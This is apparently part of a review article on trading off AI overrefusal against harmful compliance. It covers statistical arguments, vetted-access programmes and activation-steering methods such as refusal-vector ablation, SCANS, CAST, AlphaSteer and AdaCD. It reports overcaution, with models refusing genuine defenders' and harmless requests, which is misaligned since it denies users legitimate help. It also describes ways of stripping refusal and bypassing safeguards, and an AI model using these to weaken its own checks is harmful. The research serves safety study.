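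Suppose 100 people send a model the same request, and 95 of them have legitimate reasons. Any fixed rule that depends only on the text must serve all 100 or refuse all 100. Refusing at random does not separate the two groups, because a model that refuses 30% of the time will refuse about 30% of each. In the signal detection formulas, H equals F, so d′ is zero, and no steering, retraining or reasoning can raise it. For these requests, each percentage point cut from the overrefusal rate adds a point to the harmful compliance rate.

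The developer can still decide which error is less harmful. Suppose 95 legitimate users and 5 attackers send the same prompt. If a full answer is worth 1 unit to each legitimate user and lets each attacker do 30 units of harm, serving everyone yields 95 − 150 = −55, which is worse than refusing everyone. The break-even point is 19 units of harm per attacker. Anthropic reasoned this way when it launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It expected many false alarms but judged that misuse could be catastrophic.

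The argument holds strictly only when a legitimate user and an attacker send exactly the same input. A long conversation may include source code, logs and earlier questions that an attacker would have to fake, so more context makes exact matches rarer, though it can't rule them out.

### Real defenders, refused

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied how models treat genuine defenders. They used 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. The models date from 2024, so these results don't describe current ones.

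The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", 2.72 times the 11.2% rate for requests without them. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (tightening a computer's settings against intrusion), 34.3% of those about malware analysis, and none about log analysis.

These figures probably overstate the problem. Campbell and colleagues describe the requests without alarming words as semantically equivalent to the others, but the overall refusal rate of 12.2% implies that they compared about 120 requests containing such words with all the rest. The requests in the two groups may well have been for different things. They also counted refusals with a script that flagged 50% of a validation sample, while human raters flagged 35%. The script treats any reply with a phrase like "could be used for" as a refusal, and a full answer about malware might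 easily contain such a phrase, so the overcount may be largest for the tasks with the highest refusal rates.

Alarming words explain only part of the pattern. A classifier given a numerical summary of each request's meaning predicted refusals with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.57 for one given only the alarming words and any claims of authorisation. Only about one request in 20 contained an alarming word, which limited the word-based classifier. Still, the models seem to have refused requests that were close in meaning to an attack, and defenders cannot avoid that by choosing milder words.

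### Whether to believe a stated purpose

The students sometimes explained their requests, for instance by saying that they were on the defending team. The models refused 21.8% of the requests that included such a statement and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers rewrote those requests without it, refusals fell to 13.7%.

The evidence for this effect is thin. The published rates imply only about 130 requests with a statement of authorisation, so the fall is roughly ten refusals. Some of it may be chance, because the paper describes rewriting requests that the models had already refused, and retrying a refused request can only lower the count. The highest rate in the study, 50% for requests with both an alarming word and a statement, seems to be based on about ten requests. But nothing in the data suggests that stating their authorisation helped the students.

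Campbell and colleagues suggest that a justification may signal that the topic is sensitive, or that models have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks. They regard either as a failure, because real security work has explicit, auditable authorisation that a model should be able to take into account. But a sentence in a prompt is not auditable, and an attacker can type the same one, so a model that relies on stated purposes helps attackers as well as legitimate users.

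Whether distrust is an error depends on who makes the claim. Suppose 19 of the 95 legitimate users state their authorisation, and so do four of the five attackers. Then 17% of the people making the claim are attackers, compared with 1% of those who say nothing, so the model is right to be more suspicious of the claim. This would stop working once attackers learned that the claim leads to refusals, because they would leave it out and only honest users would be refused for making it. A model that gives the claim no weight in either direction avoids both problems, but the 100 identical requests remain as hard to separate as before.

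A confession of harmful intent is different, because a legitimate user has no reason to fake one. A model can safely refuse to help someone who announces a plan to blow up a building, even if it would give anyone else the information they requested.

### Judging the reply

A model that cannot tell who is asking can still control how much it gives away. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this with a method that Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They designed it for dual-use requests, whose answers have both legitimate and harmful uses. In their example, OpenAI's earlier model o3 fully answered a neutral-sounding request for a pyrotechnic calculation, but refused when a slightly different wording of the same request sounded more suspicious.

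Safe-completion training judges the reply instead of the user's intent. It begins as deliberative alignment does, with examples in which a model reasons about the written safety rules. The examples teach three kinds of reply: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then rewards each reply with

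r = h × s,

where h measures helpfulness and s measures compliance with the safety rules, both from 0 to 1. A refusal with useful alternatives earns some credit for helpfulness.

Suppose a full answer to a dual-use request scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a general overview scores 0.6 and 1. Multiplying each pair of scores gives rewards of 0.09, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours the overview. The model can give this same reply to all 100 people in the opening example. If the overview is worth 0.5 units to each of the 95 legitimate users and enables 3 units of harm by each of the 5 attackers, its net benefit is 47.5 − 15 = 32.5 units, which is better than either a full answer or a refusal.

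Giving a partial answer works only if the useful part can be separated from the dangerous part. An engineer who has to prove that a repair stops an attack needs a working attack to test it with, so an overview is almost useless to them.

Yuan and colleagues trained one version of a model similar to o4-mini to refuse and another to give safe completions, with no other differences between them. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the rest, apart from a small decline on malicious prompts about crime. In a separate comparison on 2,000 prompts, human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion version's replies safe, against 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion version's reply more helpful 53% of the time and the other version's more helpful 30%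 of the time.

The results provide less evidence about overrefusal, because the paper reports helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4, averaged over safe replies only, rather than refusal rates. The largest gain, of more than one point, was on malicious prompts. Much of that gain could come from more informative refusals, since a bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety advice scores 2. Helpfulness rose only slightly on harmless and dual-use prompts, where overrefusal occurs. It rose by about half a point on 620 prompts related to biological risk, with no loss of safety.

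The training also seems to make the remaining mistakes less serious. A grading model rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies to the biology prompts as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so safe completions may account for only part of the improvement.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a more conservative version, which steers a model's activations so that the model refuses the same requests but adds explanations and constructive alternatives. Unnecessary refusals happen just as often, but they do less harm.

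One objection to partial help is that partial answers add up. Yuan and colleagues describe attackers who open with a respectable pretext, such as coursework, and then lead the model from general discussion to quantities and working code. They answer that the penalty grows with the amount of actionable detail, so later replies should stop short even if earlier ones did not. This is convincing when the danger lies in the details, which general overviews do not supply, but less so when it lies in combining individually harmless facts, especially if the attacker spreads the questions over several conversations. Detecting this tactic requires a record of what each user has asked. Anthropic keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, and it analyses past use for patterns of misuse.

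### Vetting the user

A developer can also separate identical requests by learning about the people who send them. Suppose a vetting process approves 80 of the 95 legitimate users and one of the five attackers, and the model serves only approved users. Both error rates then depend on the quality of the vetting. Here, overrefusal is 15.8% and harmful compliance is 20%, which gives a d′ of 1.8, compared with zero from the text alone.

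OpenAI began vetting security professionals in February 2026 through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. By April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses to a request for a working demonstration of a published software flaw. For ordinary users, GPT-5.5 either blocked the request or offered safer help, such as a tool to check for vulnerable versions. For vetted users, it wrote the demonstration but still refused to run the attack on a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber ran it for a smaller group of specialists.

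OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5 and did not expect it to be much more capable. In effect, the company applied different thresholds to different users. Its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, released on November 5, 2026, is also far more capable. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), the model produced working exploits for 948 Linux vulnerabilities, compared with 166 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave it first to a select group of approved customers.

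Anthropic divides access in a similar way. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) presents one underlying model under two names. Fable 5.2 is available to all users, with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5.2 is for approved users in security and biomedical research. When Fable's filters flag a request, most of Anthropic's applications pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology. A user whose harmless request is flagged therefore usually still gets an answer, though a weaker one.

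Anthropic's experience with biology suggests where better filters stop helping. The August 2026 update that cut false alarms on Fable 5 mainly helped people with everyday health and educational questions, whose wording usually shows they are harmless. Professional research stayed blocked, and Anthropic planned to allow it for vetted researchers.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels of access, all of which include Mythos.

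| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team | Authorised attacks to test systems, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks to test critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, with review involving the US government | 25 |

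Even approved users may meet some refusals of permitted work, and every level bars requests with a stated malicious purpose.

### Exclusion and misuse

Vetting makes access depend on what users can prove rather than what they intend. In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O'Shei (2026) objects that this favours companies that can afford the paperwork, while the volunteers who maintain the open-source software those companies depend on have no corporate security budget. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to address this. Individual researchers and open-source maintainers can apply for Anthropic's Defense level, and Anthropic promises a decision in about two days. The company's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also announces a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense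 program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that OpenAI says it uses objective criteria to reach legitimate users "of all sizes".

These measures still leave out some legitimate users. Anthropic's programme requires a paid plan, and an individual needs a government photo ID. An independent tester whose work involves writing exploits cannot get Red Team access without an organisation. An October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also lists reasons for refusing organisations that have little to do with their intentions, such as a legal environment in which someone might compel them to hand over access. An honest defender could therefore still be overrefused because of the country they work in.

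Vetting also fails if the developer lacks the information it needs. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government ordered the company on June 12 to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored access to Fable 5 on July 1.

Stolen access is a more direct threat, since a thief who takes over an approved account gets the approved user's threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic respond mainly with account security. Both require phishing-resistant logins for their more permissive access, and Anthropic's Red Team level adds background checks and devices that the organisation controls. Anthropic limits access keys to seven days at the Defense level and will stop accepting them there on December 15, 2026. These rules should make theft harder, but organisations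 attest to many of the controls themselves, so the protection depends partly on their honesty.

Login rules cannot stop an approved professional from attacking a system without permission, because identity is only a proxy for intent. OpenAI acknowledges that wider access will require more confidence about which systems users are targeting and whether they have authorisation. Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also requires data retention by default to look for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. Monitoring can expose a dishonest insider, but perhaps only after the damage is done.

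Attackers may also not need an approved account. Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals mostly burden defenders, because attackers can use models without safeguards. How true this is depends on what those models can do. The June order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, so blocking this behaviour probably did very little to hinder attackers. Anthropic still trained a stricter filter, which stopped the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

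## Can overrefusal be removed inside a model without weakening true refusal?

Vetting and filters act outside the model, but a developer who controls the model can also try to remove overrefusal from the inside. This is the first point on which the four views predict different results. If one control sets both errors, any internal change that lets more borderline prompts through should also let more harmful ones through, at the rate expected from moving a single threshold. If judging harm and deciding to refuse are separable, changing only the decision should leave true refusal intact. If both errors come from surface cues, a fix should work well on prompts like those used to design it and poorly on others. If the prompt lacks the deciding facts, no internal change can help, because identical prompts produce identical activations.

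### Two refusal vectors and their overlap

Wang and colleagues ran the best-known test in 2024, on models that are now outdated. They computed a true-refusal vector by comparing 128 harmful prompts with 128 everyday ones, and a false-refusal vector by comparing 128 borderline prompts from the hardest part of OR-Bench with everyday ones. They kept only those harmful and borderline prompts that the model was likely to refuse, judging this by the probability that its reply would open with a word such as "Sorry". They computed candidate vectors at every layer and at several token positions, then chose the one whose removal reduced refusal most.

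They then ablated each vector at every layer and token in Llama 2 7B. A developer can build this change into the weights once, so the edited model needs no more compute to run than the original.

| Vector removed | Borderline prompts answered | Harmful prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.8% | 2.3% |
| True-refusal | 100% | 93.0% |
| False-refusal | 100% | 46.1% |
| False-refusal, without the overlap | 65.6% | 3.1% |

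Removing the true-refusal vector had roughly the same effect as moving a threshold. Under the bell-curve assumption, moving the threshold far enough to let all 128 borderline test prompts through would raise harmful compliance to about 93% or more. Removing the false-refusal vector also let every borderline prompt through, but it had only half the effect on harmful prompts. The two vectors therefore overlap but are not the same.

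For the last row, Wang and colleagues took out the overlap. If v is the true-refusal vector, scaled to length one, and w is the false-refusal vector, the new vector is

w′ = w − (v·w)v.

Subtracting the part of w that points along v, a step called orthogonalisation, leaves w′ at right angles to v. Removing w′ let through fewer borderline prompts than removing w, but compliance with harmful prompts barely rose. Moving the threshold to get the same benefit would have raised it to about 29%. The separation (d′) increased from 0.9 to 2.3.

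### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose activations have two coordinates, x and y, and the model refuses when x + 0.5y exceeds 4. The true-refusal vector is (1, 0) and the false-refusal vector is (0.6, 0.8). A harmful prompt at (5, 1) scores 5.5 and a borderline prompt at (3, 3) scores 4.5, so the model refuses both.

The harmful prompt's activation along the false-refusal vector is 5 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 3.8. Removing the raw vector subtracts 3.8 × (0.6, 0.8), which leaves (2.72, −2.04), with a score of 1.70. The same operation moves the borderline prompt to (0.48, −0.36), with a score of 0.30, and the model now answers both prompts.

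Subtracting the overlap with the true-refusal vector, (0.6, 0), leaves (0, 0.8), which scales to (0, 1) at length one. Removing that vector only sets y to zero, so the prompts move to (5, 0) and (3, 0) and score 5 and 3. The model refuses the harmful prompt and answers the borderline one.

The gap between the two scores grew from 1 to 2. A uniform shift would have left it at 1. Ablation applies the same rule to every prompt, but it changes each score in proportion to the prompt's activation along the removed vector, and in this example the borderline prompt had the larger activation.

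The harmful prompt's safety margin still fell, from 1.5 to 1. A jailbreak that lowers x by 1.2 would reduce the prompt's score to 4.3 in the original model, which would still refuse, but to 3.8 in the edited model, which would comply. A jailbreak that lowers y would have no effect on the edited model. Wang and colleagues tested only plain harmful requests, so their tests can't show which kind of attack matters more in practice or reveal the hidden damage that Goyal and Daumé found with other steering methods.

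### Results on other models and prompts

The table shows results for the orthogonalised edit on all five models. The first three columns use test prompts from the same sources as the vectors. The last three use 66 harmless XSTest prompts, chosen because Llama 2 7B tended to refuse them, and 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench. A different judge scored the harmful replies, so the figures for Llama 2 7B differ slightly from those above.

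| Model | OR-Bench answered | Harmful answered | d′ | XSTest answered | JailbreakBench answered | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 60.9% → 74.2% | 3.2% → 2.3% | 2.1 → 2.6 | 56.1% → 57.6% | 5% → 5% | 1.8 → 1.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.3% → 47.6% | 3.1% → 6.1% | 1.3 → 1.5 | 86.4% → 93.9% | 4% → 6% | 2.8 → 3.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.8% → 65.6% | 1.6% → 5.4% | 1.1 → 2.0 | 13.6% → 42.4% | 3% → 5% | 0.8 → 1.5 |
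| Llama 2 13B | 5.5% → 26.7% | 1.6% → 2.3% | 0.5 → 1.4 | 24.3% → 34.8% | 2% → 4% | 1.4 → 1.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.7% → 30.5% | 2.3% → 0.8% | 0.3 → 1.9 | 40.9% → 51.5% | 5% → 5% | 1.4 → 1.7 |

The separation grew in every model on familiar prompts, but on unfamiliar ones the growth was clear only in Llama 2 7B. Compliance on OKTest, a third set of borderline prompts, changed by −1 to +6 percentage points. The vector seems to capture a mix of what makes a model refuse harmless prompts in general and what OR-Bench's prompts have in common.

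The method did worse on later models. In *Please refuse to answer me!*, Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) reran it on Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B, averaging three benchmarks for each type of error. Overrefusal in Llama 3 fell from 32.6% to 21.8%, but harmful compliance rose from 0.7% to 3.7%. Moving the refusal threshold to get the same drop in overrefusal would have raised harmful compliance to only about 1.7%. Harmful compliance also rose by more than a threshold move would predict in Gemma 2 (from 0.3% to 2.8%) and Qwen3 (from 0.6% to 2.0%).

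Aravindan and colleagues tested a vector that makes a model more willing to accept correction or shutdown. Adding it to Qwen 2.5 7B raised compliance with harmful requests from 28.7% to 45.0%. Removing the vector's overlap with the refusal direction did not fully reverse the increase, possibly because later layers mix perpendicular directions. More elaborate corrections can also fail. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) describes a self-awareness vector that made Llama 3.1 8B refuse to explain the easiest way to "sever" one's employment. The model still refused after the researchers optimised the vector.

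### Taking out only part of the overlap

Full orthogonalisation leaves some overrefusal in place, because it protects everything that borderline prompts share with harmful ones. After it, Llama 2 7B still refused to explain how to cut the heads off fish for cooking, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a shared feature of violence. They therefore added a setting, λ, for how much of the overlap to take out:

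w′ = w − λ(v·w)v.

At λ = 1 the vectors are at right angles, and at λ = 0 the false-refusal vector is unchanged. In the two-dimensional example, the harmful prompt scores 4.39 at λ = 0.8, so the model barely refuses it. At λ = 0.6 the score is 3.67, so the model answers.

Llama 2 7B behaved similarly. At 0.8 it answered the fish question but warned that removing the head could harm the fish's health, and at 0.6 it gave instructions without the warning. It still refused at 0.8 to write shop software that sets prices by the customer's ethnicity, but it agreed at 0.6.

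Lowering λ quickly raised harmful compliance in Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. In Llama 2 13B, harmful compliance stayed low while the model answered many more borderline prompts. Wang and colleagues infer that the two vectors were already well separated in the 13B model, leaving little overlap to remove. They also suggest that heavy safety training had made this model so strict that any loosening would lead it to answer borderline prompts first.

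The second explanation needs only one threshold. If a model answers 5.5% of borderline prompts and 1.6% of harmful ones, its harmful prompts may be far above the refusal threshold, and a developer could then loosen the threshold a good deal before the model answers noticeably more of them. The cosine similarity between the two raw vectors in each model would help decide between the explanations, since the first requires a much lower value in the 13B model. Changing λ can also change which vector the procedure selects. In Llama 3 8B, the best true-refusal vectors were at layer 13, while the best false-refusal vectors moved to about layer 24 as λ increased, so some of the protection may come from editing a different layer.

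### SCANS: classify the prompt, then steer

Cao, Yang and Zhao (2024) built *SCANS* to reduce overrefusal. It steers the model towards refusal if a prompt looks harmful and away from it otherwise.

The activations at the end of a borderline prompt may already reflect a mistaken refusal, which would mislead a classifier. SCANS therefore appends a word of agreement such as "Sure" to the prompt and measures how the activations change between the end of the prompt and the end of that word. It treats the prompt as harmful if the cosine similarity between this change and the average change for known harmful prompts reaches a threshold.

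The table shows the results on XSTest, which contains 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts. All six models date from 2023 or 2024.

| Model | Harmless refused | Harmful answered | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 58.0% → 9.2% | 0% → 6.5% | cannot be computed → 2.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 34.4% → 7.2% | 0.5% → 2.5% | 3.0 → 3.4 |
| Vicuna 7B | 20.8% → 5.6% | 12.0% → 13.0% | 2.0 → 2.7 |
| Vicuna 13B | 16.8% → 9.2% | 2.0% → 6.5% | 3.0 → 2.8 |
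| Llama 3 8B | 13.6% → 4.0% | 10.0% → 4.4% | 2.4 → 3.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.2% → 10.4% | 20.0% → 8.9% | 1.7 → 2.6 |

SCANS reduced both overrefusal and harmful compliance in Llama 3 and Gemma 2. In the other four models, it reduced overrefusal but somewhat increased harmful compliance, and in Vicuna 13B the result looks like a shift in the refusal threshold.

Almost all the remaining errors come from the classifier. The precision and recall that Cao and colleagues report for Llama 2 7B imply that the classifier flagged 95% of XSTest's harmful prompts and about 11% of its harmless ones. The steered model refused 93.5% of the harmful prompts and 9.2% of the harmless ones. The steering was strong enough to override the model's own tendency to refuse or comply, so the classifier's output in effect determined whether the model refused.

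That classifier has its own threshold. Raising it from 0.60 to 0.80 cut refusals of harmless prompts from 65.2% to 3.6% and raised compliance with harmful ones from 0% to 29%. Because Cao and colleagues chose 0.75 from this same comparison, the XSTest results probably slightly overstate how well the method works. On OR-Bench's hard prompts, Llama 2 7B still refused 60.2%, down from 91.1%.

Steering also lowered Llama 2 7B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 47.2% to 40.5%, while Wang and colleagues' edit left it at 47.2%. In their comparison on XSTest, which used human raters, their edited model answered 85.2% of harmless prompts and no harmful ones. With SCANS, the model answered 91.8% of harmless prompts and 6.5% of harmful ones.

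### CAST and AlphaSteer: add refusal only where needed

Conditional activation steering (CAST) adds refusal but does not remove it. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) computed a condition vector from 4,050 harmful prompts and as many everyday ones. If a new prompt's activations match the condition vector closely enough, CAST adds a refusal vector; otherwise it leaves the model unchanged. A search over layers and thresholds finds the setting that best separates the two sets of training prompts.

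On Qwen 1.5, refusal of harmful prompts rose from 45.8% to 90.7%, and refusal of harmless ones from 0% to 2.2%. On Hermes 2 Pro, which had little safety training, refusal of harmful prompts rose from 19.3% to 83.3%, and refusal of harmless ones from 1.0% to 2.4%. The harmless prompts were everyday instructions, which are much easier to recognise as harmless than borderline prompts are.

AlphaSteer does without a yes-or-no condition. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replaced the fixed steering vector with one calculated from the prompt's own activations h:

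h′ = h + λΔh,

where λ is now the steering strength and Δ is a matrix. They chose Δ so that Δh is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal vector for harmful ones. The first condition restricts Δ to the null space of the harmless activations, meaning the directions in which those activations have no component.

For example, suppose harmless prompts have activations at (3, 0) and (5, 0) and a harmful one is at (4, 2). The second coordinate is zero for the harmless prompts, so Δ can add half the refusal vector for each unit of that coordinate without changing them. The harmful prompt then gets the full vector. A borderline prompt at (4, 1) gets half of it, which may or may not be enough to make the model refuse. In a real model, harmless prompts' activations have some component in every direction, so AlphaSteer treats the smallest components as if they were zero.

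Sheng and colleagues compared several methods on seven families of jailbreak. The table gives their averages for Llama 3.1 8B, along with results on harmless XSTest prompts and on school mathematics. The third row is for a fixed vector based on Wang and colleagues' method.

| Intervention | Jailbreaks refused | XSTest answered | Mathematics correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0% | 92.4% | 81% |
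| Refusal vector on every prompt | 100% | 4.0% | 65% |
| Fixed vector without false-refusal overlap | 82.8% | 62.0% | 80% |
| CAST | 80.6% | 90.0% | 0% |
| AlphaSteer | 91.9% | 91.2% | 84% |

CAST scored zero in mathematics because it mistook the problems for harmful prompts and triggered refusal. This happened in all three models that Sheng and colleagues tested, although compliance on XSTest hardly changed, so an overrefusal benchmark can miss this kind of failure. AlphaSteer's harmless training set included 900 mathematics problems and 4,000 CoCoNot prompts, so it was trained on the kinds of prompt used to test it in the comparison. Its weakest result on Llama 3.1 was against requests in cipher, where the model refused 63%.

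Methods that only add refusal can protect a model without causing much new overrefusal, but they cannot reduce the overrefusal it already has. With AlphaSteer, all three models answered a slightly smaller share of XSTest prompts. Gemma 2's share, for example, fell from 82.0% to 79.2%. A method that only removes refusal cannot make a model refuse harmful prompts more often, so an intervention must be able to both add and remove refusal to reduce both errors.

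Other designs differ mainly in what they measure. *ALTSTEER* describes AdaSteer, which sets the steering strength from both a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction, and SafeSwitch, which uses a separate probe of the model's internal states. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) sets a strength for each token and reports a better balance than AlphaSteer on three models. In its tests, AlphaSteer did especially badly on Qwen 2.5 7B, but Sheng and colleagues had found almost no loss of ability on that model, so AlphaSteer's results seem to depend a good deal on the set-up.

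A gate can also make overrefusal worse. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) measures how far a prompt's activations already point along the refusal direction and pushes them further by that amount. It leaves them unchanged if they point the other way. If the model is about to refuse a harmless prompt, the prompt's activations probably point towards refusal, so this method would make the refusal firmer.

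### Adaptive contrastive decoding

AdaCD, a contrastive decoding method from Qi and colleagues, changes the probabilities of the next token and leaves the activations alone. It runs the model twice, once normally and once with a system prompt that tells it to refuse, and compares the token scores to find which tokens the instruction to refuse favours. It then boosts or suppresses those tokens.

AdaCD boosts or suppresses refusal depending on how close the normal model already is to refusing. It boosts refusal only if both versions of the model prefer the same next token and the normal version is at least 90% as confident in that token as the other version. Otherwise, it suppresses refusal. This rule is based on the idea that a model refuses harmful prompts with confidence but is often less certain about borderline ones. For example, when Qwen3 8B overrefused a question about killing someone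 in a video game, "Sure" was still among its five most likely first tokens, though with a probability of only 0.41%.

Qi and colleagues also tested versions that always boost or always suppress refusal, which shows how much choosing between the two contributes. The table averages their results over Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B.

| Rule | Harmless refused | Harmful answered | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
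| Unchanged model | 29.5% | 0.5% | 3.1 |
| Always boost refusal | 48.0% | 0.2% | 3.0 |
| Always suppress refusal | 14.8% | 2.5% | 3.0 |
| Choose for each prompt | 19.2% | 0.5% | 3.5 |

The two fixed rules moved the threshold in opposite directions and left the separation where it was. Only the adaptive rule widened it.

AdaCD's gate measures how confident the model is in refusing, not how harmful the prompt is, so it cannot correct confident overrefusals. With AdaCD, Gemma 2 still refused 62.6% of OR-Bench's prompts, down from 78.7%. The gate could also help an attacker, because a jailbreak that makes the model hesitate would switch AdaCD to suppressing refusal. The tests did not cover this case, since their harmful prompts were plain requests.

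### Do models see borderline prompts as harmful?

A gate based on the model's own classification of harm works only if the model classifies borderline prompts correctly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Safety Representation*, suggest that it doesn't. They trained simple classifiers on the activations of three open models to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, then applied them to harmless OR-Bench prompts that the models had refused. The classifiers labelled most of these prompts as harmful.

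This seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues, who found that models internally represent many overrefused prompts as harmless. But in the new study, the models had refused all the harmful training prompts and answered all the harmless ones, so a classifier could have learned to detect an upcoming refusal instead of harmfulness. The researchers also read the activations at the last token of the input, where Zhao and colleagues had found mainly the refusal signal. A fairer test would read them at the end of the user's instruction and include harmful prompts that the model answers.

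MOSR, a method for reducing overrefusal, trains the model to move its representations of harmful exchanges away from their original form, but gives less weight to exchanges that resemble overrefused prompts. It also places a short harmful opening before each refusal in the training data, so the model has more context to base its refusal on.

In Llama 3 8B, MOSR lowered average attack success across several attack families from 18.0% to 8.2% and average overrefusal across three benchmarks from 45.3% to 26.3%. In Mistral 7B, attack success fell from 46.5% to 8.3%, but overrefusal rose from 19.9% to 28.8%. The separation between harmful and harmless requests (d′) grew by about 1 in each model.

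The harmful openings seem to contribute little to that gain. In Mistral, a longer opening cut refusals of OR-Bench prompts from 50.0% to 17.7% but raised compliance on HarmBench from 11.3% to 46.7%, which is close to the effect of shifting the refusal threshold. The weighting probably contributes more, because it treats harmful examples differently depending on how closely they resemble borderline prompts.

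### Which predictions held

The strict version of the single-control view is wrong, because orthogonalisation in Llama 2 7B, SCANS in Llama 3 and Gemma 2, and AdaCD on average all did better than moving the threshold could. It does correctly predict the results of methods that treat all prompts alike, such as AdaCD's two fixed rules and the removal of the true-refusal vector. A looser version, in which the model adds up several signals and makes one decision, is still consistent with all these results. The two-dimensional example has only one score and one threshold, but orthogonalisation still works there because it removes a signal that matters more for borderline prompts.

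The separable-processes view correctly predicts that some overrefusal can be removed while true refusal stays largely intact. But these experiments don't show that the removable part lies between judgement and decision. Wang and colleagues computed both of their vectors from tokens just before the reply, so the vectors may divide the decision into parts without affecting the judgement. LLM-VA and HARC test the link between judgement and decision more directly.

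The surface-cue view best explains where the methods fail. It would explain why the false-refusal vector transferred weakly from OR-Bench to OKTest, and why CAST refused mathematics problems that resembled neither of its training sets. Better training prompts for the gate might fix such failures.

The benchmarks here don't test the view that prompts lack the facts needed to decide whether to refuse, because they all give each prompt a single correct label. The view's prediction follows from how the methods work, since each method decides from the model's processing of the text.

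## Do benchmarks that measure both errors show a trade-off?

Every large benchmark that measures both errors, from OR-Bench to those of 2026, shows a trade-off across models. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. This is weak evidence that reducing one error must increase the other, because each developer chooses its own refusal threshold, and differences between developers' models mostly reflect those choices.

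### Building a joint benchmark

A model can avoid overrefusal by always answering and avoid harmful compliance by always refusing, so a benchmark that measures both needs harmless and harmful prompts. The two sets should look alike. If the harmless prompts were all everyday questions, nearly every model would answer them all, and the benchmark would detect overrefusal only in a model that refused almost everything.

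Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote both sets of questions in *XSTest* by hand. They began with 250 harmless questions of ten types, including words with two meanings ("kill a Python process"), figures of speech, definitions and historical events. They then changed as few words as possible to make each question clearly harmful. Killing a process, for example, became killing a person. The harmful set has only 200 questions because, for discrimination and privacy, one harmful question is the counterpart of two harmless ones.

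The researchers also labelled the replies by hand. The table shows only outright refusals, along with the separation calculated from them. All these models date from 2023.

| Model | Harmless refused | Harmful refused | Separation (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 23.5% | 1.7 |
| Mistral 7B with a safety prompt | 9.6% | 87.5% | 2.5 |
| Llama 2 70B with its original system prompt | 38.0% | 99.5% | 2.9 |
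| Llama 2 70B without it | 14.0% | 97.5% | 3.0 |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 97.5% | 3.5 |

Mistral 7B had the best score on the harmless questions but also answered most of the harmful ones, which shows why the benchmark needs both kinds. Llama 2's system prompt mainly moved the model's threshold for refusing, and Meta stopped recommending it after an early version of the paper drew attention to the overrefusal. GPT-4 refused as many harmful questions as Llama 2 did without its system prompt, but fewer than half as many harmless ones, so even then a model's refusal rate on harmful requests did not determine its overrefusal rate.

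XSTest's harmful questions serve mainly as a check on its harmless ones, and Röttger and colleagues warn that they are not a full safety test. They also point out that XSTest can reveal specific weaknesses in a model, but that a good score does not establish general strength.

### OR-Bench and its labels

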